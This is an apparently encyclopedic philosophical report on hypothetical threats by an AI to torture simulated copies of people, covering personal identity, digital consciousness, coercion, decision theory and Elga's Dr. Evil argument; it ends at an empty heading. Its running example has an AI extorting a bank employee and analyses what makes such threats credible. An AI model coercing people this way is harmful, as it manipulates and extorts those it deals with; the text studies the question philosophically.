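# Threats to torture simulated copies of people

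## What such a threat consists of, and the ideas needed to judge it

A threat to torture simulated copies of people is an attempt at coercion. The threatener, in most versions an artificial intelligence, says it will simulate the target or other people on a computer and make the simulated people suffer unless the target obeys. Nobody can yet simulate a human being in this sense, so the known cases are thought experiments. Philosophers and writers on AI safety have worked on them since the early 2000s because judging such a threat requires answers to questions that are easy to leave open in the abstract: what makes a future person me, whether a computation can feel pain, when to believe a threat, and how to choose when someone else can predict or duplicate my choices.

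In a simple version of the threat, an AI system tells a bank employee in a message that it has a detailed scan of her brain and will start a thousand simulations of her unless she moves ten million dollars to a certain account by noon. Each simulation would remember her life up to that morning and then spend what feels like a year in agony.

In this report, a simulation of a person is a computation that reproduces the person's mental processes. A copy is a duplicate, simulated or physical, that starts with the same memories and character as the original.

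### Three levers

The employee might give in because she cares about the copies as she cares about herself. People dread a painful operation next week because they expect to be the one on the table, and a copy will remember being her as clearly as she will next week. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that an emulation of a human brain could count as survival for the person emulated, much as waking from a coma does. On that view she has at least some reason to dread what happens to the copies, though it is hard to say how much, since she will also go on living outside the machine.

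The threat can also work by making the employee fear that she is already a copy. This fear can affect even someone who doesn't care what happens to copies of her. If the AI relies on her concern for copies, it can wait until she refuses before it simulates anyone. But to make her doubt her own situation, it must already be running simulations of her, each sitting at what looks like her desk and reading what looks like the same message. She then cannot rule out that she is one of them and would be tortured if she refused.

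The threat can also exploit ordinary moral concern by multiplying the number of victims. The simulated people need not resemble the employee, so the AI could invent a million strangers and threaten to torture them. Unlike a kidnapper, who has to find and hold every hostage, the AI needs only computing time. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, and that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If they are right, more hardware would allow more victims, and faster hardware would make each victim experience a longer ordeal in the same hour. Bostrom calls wrongs done to conscious minds inside a computation "mind crime".

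One message can combine all of these, and considering them separately helps because a reply to one may not answer another. If the employee had proof that she is made of flesh and blood, she would no longer fear being a copy, but the proof would not protect the million strangers.

### What the threat takes for granted

For the message to give the employee a reason to act, several things must be true, or at least likely enough in her eyes:

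- A person can be simulated.
- The simulation can suffer.
- The threatener has the computing power and, if it wants to copy a particular person, enough information about her.
- The threatener would carry out the threat if she refused.
- She can tell that all of this is so.

None of them has to be certain, but their probabilities multiply. If she gives each of the first four a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, she should think there is about a 6% chance that the torture would follow a refusal. A threatener can try to make up for this low probability by threatening more victims, which is one reason the numbers in some of these cases grow so large.

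The employee would have difficulty telling whether the threat is real. Bostrom and Shulman observe that someone could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds invisibly, all within one computer. To protect such minds, they suggest inspectors, themselves digital minds, that would have full access to a machine and would discard their memories after reporting whether a crime was under way. The same invisibility makes it hard for a threatener to prove that the copies exist. Without some trusted inspection, the employee has only the word of a party that is trying to coerce her, and she can't distinguish a bluff from a real threat by what appears on her screen.

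Whether a simulation can suffer is disputed. Bostrom and Shulman affirm the substrate-independence thesis, which holds that a system with the right computational structure can be conscious whether it is made of neurons or silicon, and they conclude that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. The neuroscientist Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that computation is not sufficient and that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. One commenter in the forum discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* grants that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but points out that a simulated calculator really does add. Much of the dispute is over whether simulated pain is more like the hurricane or the calculator. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort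 14 objections to digital consciousness and show that some count only against the idea that computation is what matters, while others would rule out conscious digital machines altogether. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, whose median estimate was 90% that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, with brain simulations the most likely kind. They warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find such minds plausible. The dispute does not affect physical duplicates, since a living body with a living brain would suffer on Seth's view too. What follows assumes for the sake of argument that simulations can suffer, unless the text says otherwise.

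### Threats, offers and commitments

A threat, in the usual account, is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* explains that the difference depends on the baseline used for comparison. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires to happen. A robber's proposal to shoot you unless you hand over your wallet is a threat by both, because people normally do not get shot for keeping their wallets and nobody should shoot them. Nozick also described a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for reasons unrelated to the slave's conduct, and who one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what would normally happen, but a threat compared with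 what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the slave owner's proposal a threat. Other philosophers have criticized both his baselines and the weight he gave to the recipient's preference.

The same puzzle can arise with simulations. Suppose an AI torments simulated people every night for its own purposes, and proposes to stop if the employee pays. Anyone who intends to refuse threats but accept fair bargains needs a way to tell which of the two this proposal is.

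The economist Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, drew the line differently. A person who says he will fight if attacked is only reporting what he would want to do anyway. Schelling was interested in the person who threatens an act he would have no incentive to perform, and who announces it only to deter. From here on, "threat" means a conditional promise to do harm that the threatener would have no reason to do except to change the target's behaviour. By this test the nightly tormentor is not making a threat, though its conduct may be wrong in other ways, because it would do the harm anyway.

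Threats in Schelling's sense have a built-in weakness, because the threatener gains nothing by carrying them out. If the employee refuses, torturing a thousand copies will not get the AI the money, and it will use up computing time that the AI could use for something else. The AI wants her to believe in the torture only so that she will comply. She can work this out as well as the AI can, so she has grounds to think the threat is a bluff. An executed threat, one that the threatener carries out because the target did not comply, is a loss to both sides.

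A threatener can make its threat credible through commitment, which means binding itself in advance to an action so that others can rely on it. It might sign a contract with a third party that makes backing down expensive, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. It might also stake its reputation, so that it recovers any loss from punishing this target when later targets, having seen what happened, give in. Schelling noted that the more certain the punishment is, the less likely it is that anyone will have to inflict it. He also noted that no threat is too large if the target believes it, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. But a threat can be so awful that the target doesn't believe it.

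Torturing simulated copies may take few resources, which makes the threat easier to believe than one that would ruin the threatener to carry out. But Schelling pointed out that nobody can pledge a reputation on an outcome that others cannot observe. If no one outside the machine can see whether the copies suffered, torturing them or sparing them won't affect the AI's reputation for carrying out threats. It would have to make its commitment visible in some other way.

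If a target also commits herself, visibly binding herself never to give in, the threatener gains nothing by threatening her. But if the threatener has already bound itself to carry out the threat, both lose. Whether it is rational to refuse all threats as a policy depends on the theory of rational choice one accepts.

### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

Philosophers usually compare these theories on a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The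 predictor has gone, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

Under evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Learning that she had taken only box B would be excellent news, because the million would be there 99 times in 100. Her average payoff is $990,000 given that she takes only box B and $11,000 given that she takes both, so she takes only box B.

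Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Her choice cannot change what is already in the box. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if it is not, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way she is $1,000 ahead, so she takes both. The predictor will normally have foreseen this and left the box empty, so she will normally leave with $1,000.

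Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory, on which the agent asks what output of her decision procedure would have the best results, given that the predictor also ran that procedure or an accurate model of it. They compare the agent's procedure and the predictor's model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum if both work. When the agent imagines her procedure concluding "both boxes", she must also imagine the predictor's model concluding it and box B being empty, so she takes one box.

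Functional and evidential theorists give the same answer here for different reasons, but they disagree about another puzzle. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard version of evidential theory, the agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Causal and functional theorists both smoke. The lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so whether she has it doesn't depend on what her decision procedure concludes.

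Functional decision theory and two older, related theories, timeless and updateless decision theory, are the policy-based decision theories. Under these theories, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in copies of her and in predictors. Influence that works through prediction or similarity rather than cause and effect is called "acausal".

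Defenders of taking both boxes answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. One could just as easily imagine a predictor who rewards everyone who picks the alphabetically first option, and nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how she reasons, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. They add that a causal theorist would sign a binding contract to take only box B if she could do so before the prediction, because signing would cause the box to be full. A policy-based agent would take only box B without a contract.

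The puzzle matters for threats because a threatener who can foresee whether the target would give in is in the same position as the predictor. It applies even more directly to copies. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal theorist defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's, and the twin, reasoning identically, defects too. Evidential and functional theorists cooperate. A person facing her own simulated copies is in a similar situation, but with many twins.

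### Not knowing which one you are

Judging the fear of being a copy also requires the idea of a self-locating belief, which is a belief about one's own position in the world rather than about what the world is like. A person can have a perfect map and still not know where they are on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the idea with a story from the philosopher John Perry. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess, until he realized that the sack was in his own cart. He had known all along that some shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only once he believed that he was that shopper.

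The bank employee could be in that position. She might know for certain that there is one biological woman and a thousand simulations of her, all reading the same words, and still not know which of them she is. The best-known answer to how confident she should be either way is the philosopher Adam Elga's Indifference principle, which gives equal credence to situations in the same world that feel exactly alike.

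Beliefs about self-location can also change what a decision theory recommends. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor works by running a full simulation of the agent before filling the boxes. The agent facing the boxes may then be that simulation, in which case her choice causes box B to be full or empty. A causal decision theorist who wants the original to end up rich should then, by her own theory, take only box B if she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is more than about one in a thousand.

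## Is the torture of your copy your torture? The cases of Williams and Parfit

Suppose the AI scanned the bank employee's brain at 11:50. At 11:55 it tells her that unless she pays, it will start one copy of her from that scan and torture it for a thousand years of subjective time. The copy would remember her life up to 11:50 and nothing after, so it would not know about the threat. Suppose also that she is certain she is the woman at the desk (later cases drop this assumption), and that she is thinking only of herself. Does she have any reason to pay?

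A threat to torture a person's copy is also a threat to her if the copy's pain would be her pain, or near enough to it. Philosophers have mostly approached that question through thought experiments in which a machine moves or duplicates someone's mind.

### Williams's machine and Williams's captor

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, imagined two men, A and B, who enter a machine that extracts the information in each man's brain and puts it into the other's. Whoever wakes up in A's body has B's memories and character, and whoever wakes up in B's body has A's. Before they go in, an experimenter announces that he will give one of the two resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get the money and which should be tortured.

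Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body and the torture to A's, B asks for the reverse, and the experimenter does what B asked. The man in B's body, now in agony, remembers being A and complains that this is what he tried to avoid. The man in A's body remembers being B and is glad he chose as he did. Other combinations of choices give similar results, and so do other hopes about the machine. If B goes in wanting to escape some horrible memories, the man who wakes up in A's body is disappointed to find that he still has them. It looks as if the two men have swapped bodies, and as if A, to protect himself, should send the torture to the body he is leaving.

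Williams then asks you to imagine that a captor says he will torture you tomorrow, and you are afraid. The captor adds that by then you will have forgotten this conversation. This doesn't comfort you, since people do suffer things they have forgotten to expect. He says you will have forgotten the rest of your life as well, but you can easily imagine waking from an accident in great pain with no idea who you are. He will also give you false memories of another life, which sounds like going mad before being hurt, and that is worse. Finally, he will copy these memories from a real man's brain, so they will match that man's life.

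It doesn't seem sensible for the prisoner to stop being afraid at any point. Yet the prisoner is A, told only what will happen to A's body. If A was right to choose to have his old body tortured, the prisoner ought to be relieved.

The captor leaves out the other man, who will wake up with the prisoner's memories and the money. To test whether that omission matters, Williams lines up six cases, each ending with the torture of the man in A's body:

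1. An operation gives A total amnesia.
2. It also changes his character.
3. It gives him invented memories as well.
4. The new memories and character fit a real person, B.
5. The experimenter copies them from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
6. The experimenter does the same and also puts A's memories into B.

A clearly has reason to fear the torture in the amnesia case, and none of the next few changes seems to remove that reason. The last change affects only B. So if the man in A's body is not A at the end of the list, he is not A in case 5 either, since the same things happen to A in both, and he must have stopped being A at one of the earlier, small changes. One could answer that some of these cases are borderline. Williams replies that this answer is no use to A. He can fear pain that will be his, and he can worry that he may be the one of five people who gets hurt, but he has no way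 to expect pain that is neither quite his nor quite someone else's.

The two stories lead to opposite conclusions because we see them from different points of view. In the machine story, we watch from outside and hear two people talk afterwards in ways that fit their memories. In the captor's story, we follow one person forward from inside, and he only has to be there and awake to feel the pain. Williams points out that this reverses the common assumption that the inside view favors the mind and the outside view favors the body. Ninan (2021) says in *Williams on the Self and the Future* that much of the later discussion of the essay has been about what to make of this. Williams sides with the body, though he calls the choice risky. He distrusts the machine story because the experimenter picked the one arrangement that looks like an exchange, when he could just as well have made two people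 with A's memories.

The threat to the employee is almost exactly case 5, seen from B's side. In that case, someone puts B's memories into another man's body, leaves B alone and tortures the other man. Williams takes it as undisputed that B is still B and that the victim is someone else. His two stories conflict only when one person ends up with someone's body and another with her memories, and the employee keeps both. But the copy has her memories too, and Williams's essay offers little help in deciding whether that gives her a selfish reason to care what happens to it.

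### Parfit's replica and Parfit's division

The philosopher Parfit (1984) took up that question in *Reasons and Persons* with a story about travel to Mars. A scanner on Earth destroys the traveler's body while recording the state of every cell. It radios the record to Mars, where another machine builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. The duplicate, whom Parfit calls the Replica, wakes up remembering the booth on Earth and still has that morning's shaving cut on his lip. People disagree about whether the traveler would survive this trip or die.

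Years later the traveler uses a new scanner that doesn't destroy his body but damages his heart, leaving him only a few days to live. He speaks by video link to his Replica, who promises to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. The two men now seem clearly to be different people, since the man on Mars feels nothing when the traveler pinches himself.

Parfit distinguishes two theories of what makes someone the same person over time. On the Physical Criterion, a later person is you if he has enough of your brain, still working as the brain of a living person. On the Psychological Criterion, he is you if overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character connect him to you and have the right kind of cause. The narrow version accepts only the normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain. The wide version accepts any reliable cause,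 such as a scanner, and the widest accepts any cause. Both theories also require that the continuity not branch, because one person cannot be identical to two.

To see whether that last clause matters, Parfit imagines his own division. Surgeons transplant each half of his brain into the body of one of his two brothers, whose bodies are very like his. People have survived with half their brains destroyed, so he would presumably survive if only one transplant worked. But both work, and two people wake up remembering his life. He can't be both, since they could live on opposite sides of the Earth and one day play tennis against each other. Nothing could make him one rather than the other. If he is neither, he has died, even though he would have survived if only one transplant had worked. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"

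Parfit argues that if surgeons transplanted each half of his brain into a different body, neither of the resulting people would be him, but that this hardly matters. His relation to each of them would contain everything it would have contained if the other half had been destroyed. He says that regarding division as death is like regarding a drug that doubles your remaining years as death, except that with division the extra years run side by side. He thinks what matters in survival is the psychological relation itself, which he calls Relation R, whatever its cause. In his view, we mistake identity for what we care about because it usually accompanies this relation.

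Parfit's view also gives him a reply to Williams. He imagines a series of operations that replace more and more of his cells, and with them his memories and character, until the result is a duplicate of Greta Garbo. The person who wakes up is clearly Parfit at one end of the series and clearly not Parfit at the other. He finds it incredible that somewhere in between, a few cells could make the difference between his living and dying. He concludes that in the middle cases "Will it be me?" has no answer, even for someone who knows every fact, much as there may be no answer to whether a club that lapsed and re-formed is the same club. The captor's threat in Williams's case relies on the assumption that the question always has an answer.

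### What the employee should fear

If identity depends on the body or the brain, the employee has no selfish reason to give in, because the simulation contains none of her brain. If a person is a living organism, as some philosophers hold, the simulation is not the kind of thing that could be her. Even a flesh-and-blood duplicate would be someone else, like an identical twin who happened to share her memories. She would not feel the copy's pain, just as she would not feel a twin's, however long the torture lasted. On the same view, if the AI threatened to torture her own body for a thousand years, she should dread all of it, even if the AI promised to erase her memory first, because Williams's principle is that pain hurts about as much whatever one remembers or believes.

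If the employee cares about being the same person as the copy, the psychological theory gives the same verdict, even though the copy will have her memories, her character and her plans for the weekend. The copy and the employee both continue from the one woman who existed at 11:50, but they are two people, so the copy is not the employee. The philosopher David Lewis described division differently, as involving two overlapping people who shared their early stages all along. Parfit did not accept this description in an exchange with him, but it would not help the threatener either, because after 11:50 the employee would be one of the two people and the copy would be the other.

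The trouble with this verdict is that the threatener could easily reverse it. Suppose the scanner had killed the employee painlessly at 11:50. The copy would then be her only continuation, and on the wide version of the theory it would be her, so the torture would be hers. If she survives the scan, the same torture happens to someone else. It is hard to see why her survival should make the copy's pain matter less to her. Parfit makes the same complaint about branching in general. Whether I have reason to care about someone should depend on how he is related to me, not on what happens to a third party.

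On Parfit's own view, the threat does have some force. He argued for this view to console the dying traveler, whose prospect he considered about as good as ordinary survival. But anyone consoled by it must also fear the threat. If the Replica's forty happy years on Mars are nearly as good for the traveler as living them himself, then forty years of the Replica's torture must be nearly as bad for him as being tortured himself.

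The employee could object that the copy isn't her future, because it continues the woman of 11:50 and nothing she thinks or decides at 11:55 will reach it. Parfit's answer draws on sleeping pills he had taken, which let him stay awake for about an hour and then erased his memory of the last half of it. He once found a letter under his razor that he had written to himself during one of those lost half-hours. The man who wrote it was on a side branch, because the man who woke up continued from a slightly earlier point. Nobody thinks taking such a pill is like dying, so the five minutes since the employee's scan should make little difference.

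This comparison is weaker than it looks when applied to the employee. The pill-taker's side branch ends when he falls asleep, so only one life goes on. In the employee's case both branches go on, and she will never feel the pain. Parfit grants that when a person and his Replica exist at the same time, it makes a real difference which of them feels a pain. He also admits that the Branch-Line Case is among the hardest for his view. The traveler's concern has to go back along his own branch to the scan and then forward along the Replica's, which Parfit concedes is psychologically difficult. He thinks the difficulty is unsurprising and proves little. Someone who thinks that fear is about what will happen to oneself will take it as a sign that the traveler has no reason to fear the Replica's pain.

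On Parfit's view, the threat would be stronger if the AI made it before the scan. At 11:45, the employee's thoughts and intentions would still carry over to both later women. She would be in the position of Parfit before his division, and each of the two would be as closely connected to her as her next-day self ordinarily is. By 11:55, she and the copy are connected only through their shared past.

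### A thousand years is a long time to remain yourself

Parfit divides Relation R into connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and it comes in degrees. It is strong when there are at least half as many direct links as hold from one day to the next in almost any actual life. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness. You may have few direct links with yourself at five, but an unbroken chain of strongly connected days joins you to that child. Parfit holds that both relations matter, and he describes imaginary people who live forever but whose direct links stretch over only a few centuries. He suggests that they have reason not to think of an endless life as a single undivided one.

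The copy would be like one of them. On its first day in the machine it would be almost exactly like the employee. After fifty years its memories of the bank and of her family would be faint, and agony would have changed its character. After five hundred it might have nothing distinctive in common with her. If her selfish concern for the copy should depend on the strength of its direct psychological links to her, she should be less concerned about the later years of torture than the earlier ones.

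Suppose, for illustration, that her selfish reason to care about a moment of the copy's pain halves with every twenty years of the copy's life. Over the whole thousand years, she would then have the same selfish reason to prevent the pain as if it lasted about 29 years and her concern never faded. The last nine centuries add less than one year to that total. If continuity alone preserved a tenth of her concern, however weak the direct links became, and only the rest faded, the total would be about 126 years. Nothing in Parfit's book determines either the twenty years or the tenth, and the same arithmetic would apply to her own distant future if she lived that long.

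A threatener who accepted this reasoning would gain little by torturing one copy for longer. It would do better to torture a thousand copies from the same scan for a year each. At the made-up rate, this would count as about 983 years at full strength, because no copy would have time to drift far from her. Parfit counts the years of two people who result from a division as twice the years of one, which suggests that he would also add up the copies' years.

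### The copy's pain still matters

The argument so far has concerned only selfish reasons. If the employee concludes that the copy is someone else, she has learned only that the torture will happen to someone else. Williams notes that knowing others will be similarly mistreated may affect the prisoner through sympathy or horror at the tyrant's power. That knowledge does not change what he expects to suffer himself. If the copy can suffer, a defender of the bodily theory should regard its torture as she would her twin's, and few people would think a twin's agony unimportant because it was not their own.

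The psychological theory and Parfit's view also leave the employee with a reason to prevent the copy's pain, even if the copy is someone else. Parfit cites the philosopher John Perry, who claims that a person has some reason to prevent the pain of a complete stranger. Perry also argues that if a person's identity consists only in physical and psychological links, the mere fact that a future pain will be mine gives me no additional reason to prevent it. Parfit calls this the Extreme Claim. He says that after changing his mind about identity he cared less about his own future, but would still be greatly distressed to learn that he would later be in great pain. If Perry is right, the employee's reason to spare the copy would be as good as her reason to spare herself, so "it isn't me" is hardly a reply to the threat.

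The weakening of the psychological links between her and the copy does not help her here either. By its fifth century in the machine, the copy may share nothing with her, but its pain would be as bad as on the first day.

The employee could dismiss the copy entirely only if it felt nothing. If it does feel pain, her moral reason to prevent the torture doesn't depend on any theory of who the copy is. An AI that knew she held the bodily theory wouldn't need to scan her, since a threat to torture an invented stranger would work just as well.

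## Dr. Evil and his duplicate: the threat that works on someone who cares only for himself

The bank employee had a moral reason to spare her copy, whoever she believed the copy to be. A villain who cares only for himself has no such reason, and if he also thinks that a copy of him would be somebody else, a threat to torture it should not move him. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes a threat that should still work on him, because it leaves him unsure whether he is the copy.

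Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that would destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF). The PDF writes that it has just created a duplicate of Dr. Evil, named Dup, and placed him in a replica of the battlestation in its skepticism lab. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both men are now reading this message. If Dup deactivates his battlestation and surrenders in the next ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. The PDF apologizes for leaving out the recipient's name, explaining that "Dear Dr. Evil" would be false in one of the two places. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages.

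Several of the employee's doubts don't apply here. Dup is a biological human, so nobody disputes that he can suffer. The PDF would gain nothing by torturing him after a refusal, but its perfect honesty commits it to the threat, so Dr. Evil can't hope that it is bluffing. Dup's surrender is useless to the PDF because his controls are not connected to any bomb. The PDF wants Dr. Evil to surrender, and it made Dup only so that Dr. Evil would wonder whether he is Dup.

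Elga gives Dr. Evil two ways to reason. Before any message arrives, he might not mind the PDF making duplicates, since he knows who he is and doesn't care what happens to them. A duplicate would be just as certain of being Dr. Evil, but would be wrong. After reading the message, he might think instead that Dr. Evil and Dup are in exactly the same state of mind, so he ought to be unsure which one he is. If he is Dup and refuses, he will be tortured, and his plans aren't worth that risk. Elga thinks that only the later reasoning is correct, and that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil.

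### Why memory doesn't help

Dr. Evil will protest that he remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind. Elga answers with the case of O'Leary, a character borrowed from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary spends the night locked in the trunk of his car, knowing that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, when he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier awakening, but he would remember none at 2:00 either, so he can't work out the time from his memory.

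People are normally right to trust such memories. If you don't remember anyone tickling you in the last five minutes, you can conclude that nobody did. But if you knew that you always forget a tickling at once, the missing memory would be no evidence either way. Dr. Evil's childhood memories are likewise no evidence of which one he is, because he would have them whether he was Dr. Evil or Dup. He can still rely on them as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil. Elga compares him to someone with a transplanted memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. She can be sure that somebody once held that bear without believing that she did.

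### The Indifference principle

So far this shows only that Dr. Evil should be unsure. To say how unsure, Elga uses centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world, meaning a complete way things could be, with one person and one time marked in it. Here a single possible world gives two centered worlds, one marking Dr. Evil as he reads the message and the other marking Dup as he reads it.

Elga calls two centered worlds similar if they share the same possible world and are indistinguishable from the inside, including in apparent memories. Under his Indifference principle, similar centered worlds deserve equal credence.

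Without the requirement of a shared possible world, you would have to be as confident that you are a brain in a vat, fed your present experiences by a machine, as that you are an ordinary person reading a page. Elga rejects this stronger claim as absurd. The ordinary world and the vat world are different possible worlds, and you may reasonably think the vat world very unlikely.

That defense fails once the vats are known to exist. The philosopher Hartry Field used to tell a story about a maintenance man dusting brains in vats who notices that a program is feeding all of them the experiences of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If he is confident that some of the brains feel exactly as he does, Indifference implies that he should take seriously the possibility that he is one of them. If there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is one.

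### Al, his duplicate and a coin

Elga's proof of the principle begins with a case he calls Duplication. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him in a duplicate room. The next morning, both wake up feeling exactly alike. Al knew the plan in advance, so when he wakes he wonders whether he is Al or the duplicate.

Elga then adds a coin. In Toss and Duplication, the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate Al however it lands. Since the coin makes no difference to the duplication, Al should be exactly as confident that he is Al as he was without it. But the coin gives him something with a known chance, and Elga makes three claims about it:

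1. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he then learned that he was Al, it should still be 10%.
3. If he learned instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should still be 10%.

Equal credence follows by algebra. Let *a* be Al's credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al. By the second claim, *a* is a tenth of his total credence that he is Al, so his credence in "tails and Al" is 9*a*. By the third claim, *a* is also a tenth of the sum of "heads and Al" and "tails and duplicate", so his credence in "tails and duplicate" is 9*a* too. The two tails possibilities add up to 18*a*, and by the first claim they add up to 90%, so *a* is 5%. Heads gets 10% in total, so "heads and duplicate" gets the remaining 5%. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 5% plus 45%, or one half.

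Hardly anyone would dispute the first claim, because Al knew the coin's chances before he slept and has heard nothing about how it landed. Elga also considers the second uncontroversial, since the researchers do the same thing to Al however the coin lands. The argument depends mainly on the third. The table below lists three credences Al might have in being himself, all consistent with the first two claims, and shows what each would commit him to if he learned the information in the third.

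| Credence that he is Al | Heads, Al | Heads, duplicate | Tails, Al | Tails, duplicate | Credence in heads after learning "heads and Al, or tails and duplicate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 81% | 9% | 50% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.1% | 0.9% | 92% |

Only someone who starts with a probability of one half that he is Al keeps the probability of heads at 10%. To defend the third claim, Elga describes a last case, Coma. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but only one of the two wakes up. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they wake the duplicate and put Al into a coma. Whoever wakes up knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, which is the information in the third claim.

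Elga argues that the person who wakes should still give heads a 10% chance, because he has neither gained nor lost any information relevant to the toss. If he instead trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that he had escaped the coma and that the coin had landed heads. But the night before, when Al faced a 90% chance of a coma, he could have foreseen that whoever woke would draw this conclusion however the coin landed.

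Some readers may doubt that waking in Coma is the same as waking in Toss and Duplication and then learning the extra fact. Elga answers them with a case in which both men wake and one is put into a coma five minutes later. The man still awake has clearly just learned the extra fact. Shortening the delay to thirty seconds, or to nothing, shouldn't change what he ought to believe, and with no delay the case is the same as Coma.

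The argument also covers people who are unsure about many things besides who they are. Elga takes any two similar centered worlds, supposes that the person is in one of them, and then runs the coin argument. It works for times too, so O'Leary should think it as likely to be 1:00 as 2:00.

### What Dr. Evil stands to lose

Elga puts no numbers on Dr. Evil's choice, but suppose destroying the Earth is worth +10 to him, torture is worth −100, and surrender is worth 0 whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup. If he thinks he is equally likely to be either, refusing has an expected value of half of 10 plus half of −100, or −45, so he should surrender.

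He would reach that answer even if his credence that he is Dup were below one half. If that credence is *p*, refusing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, which is negative once *p* passes one in eleven, about 9%.

The threat depends on Dr. Evil fearing torture much more than he wants success. At even credence, he should launch the bomb if he values the destruction of the Earth at more than +100. Elga's argument is aimed at an egoist, and a fanatic could accept every step of it and still refuse to surrender.

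The decision theories that disagree about Newcomb's problem mostly agree that Dr. Evil should surrender. A causal theorist surrenders because, if he is Dup, surrendering will cause the PDF to spare him. An evidential theorist also considers that the other man will almost certainly choose as he does, but since he cares only about himself, that rarely changes the calculation. It could if the lab is on Earth. A Dup who refuses should expect that Dr. Evil has refused too, and the bomb would cut the torture short, so the PDF would do better to build its lab somewhere else. The theories also disagree if the PDF could foresee his answer before it made a duplicate, since a man known to refuse every threat might never have received the message.

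### Is the proof circular?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that Elga can keep Al's credence in heads at 10% in Coma only by assuming the equal credence that his proof is meant to establish. In their view, the man who wakes has learned something relevant to the coin, because he is no longer certain that he is Al and now knows that who he is depends on how the coin landed. If he thinks he is probably Al, he should think the coin probably landed heads.

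They make the point with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information. On waking in Coma, Al should multiply his credence in heads by a factor *F*:

*F* = P(Al) / [P(heads) × P(Al) + P(tails) × P(duplicate)]

Here P(Al) and P(duplicate) are the credences he would have on waking in Toss and Duplication. If he was 90% confident of being Al, *F* is 0.9 divided by 0.18, or 5, and his credence in heads rises from 10% to 50%. *F* equals 1, as Elga needs, only if P(Al) was one half, and any other starting value is just as consistent.

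Elga could answer by counting mistakes. If the researchers ran Coma a hundred times, the duplicate would wake in about ninety of them. People who woke up sure that the coin had landed heads would be wrong about ninety times, while people who gave heads a 10% chance would match the actual frequency. But this counts the mistakes of everyone who wakes, duplicates included. Al would never be mistaken in trusting his memories, because he wakes only when the coin lands heads. Anyone who thinks that Al may give special weight to being Al will count only Al's mistakes, so this answer won't persuade them.

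In correspondence with Azhar and colleagues, Elga suggested treating the third claim as an undefended premise, plausible even to someone who doesn't already believe Indifference. They agree that this would remove the circularity but don't find the claim plausible on its own.

Rejecting Elga's proof does little to help Dr. Evil. Azhar and colleagues deny only that logic compels him to split his credence evenly. They accept Indifference as a reasonable default when nothing favors either possibility, and they agree that he should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. To refuse under the payoffs above, he would need a positive reason to be 91% sure that he is not Dup, and an objection to Elga's proof doesn't give him one.

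### Weatherson's objections

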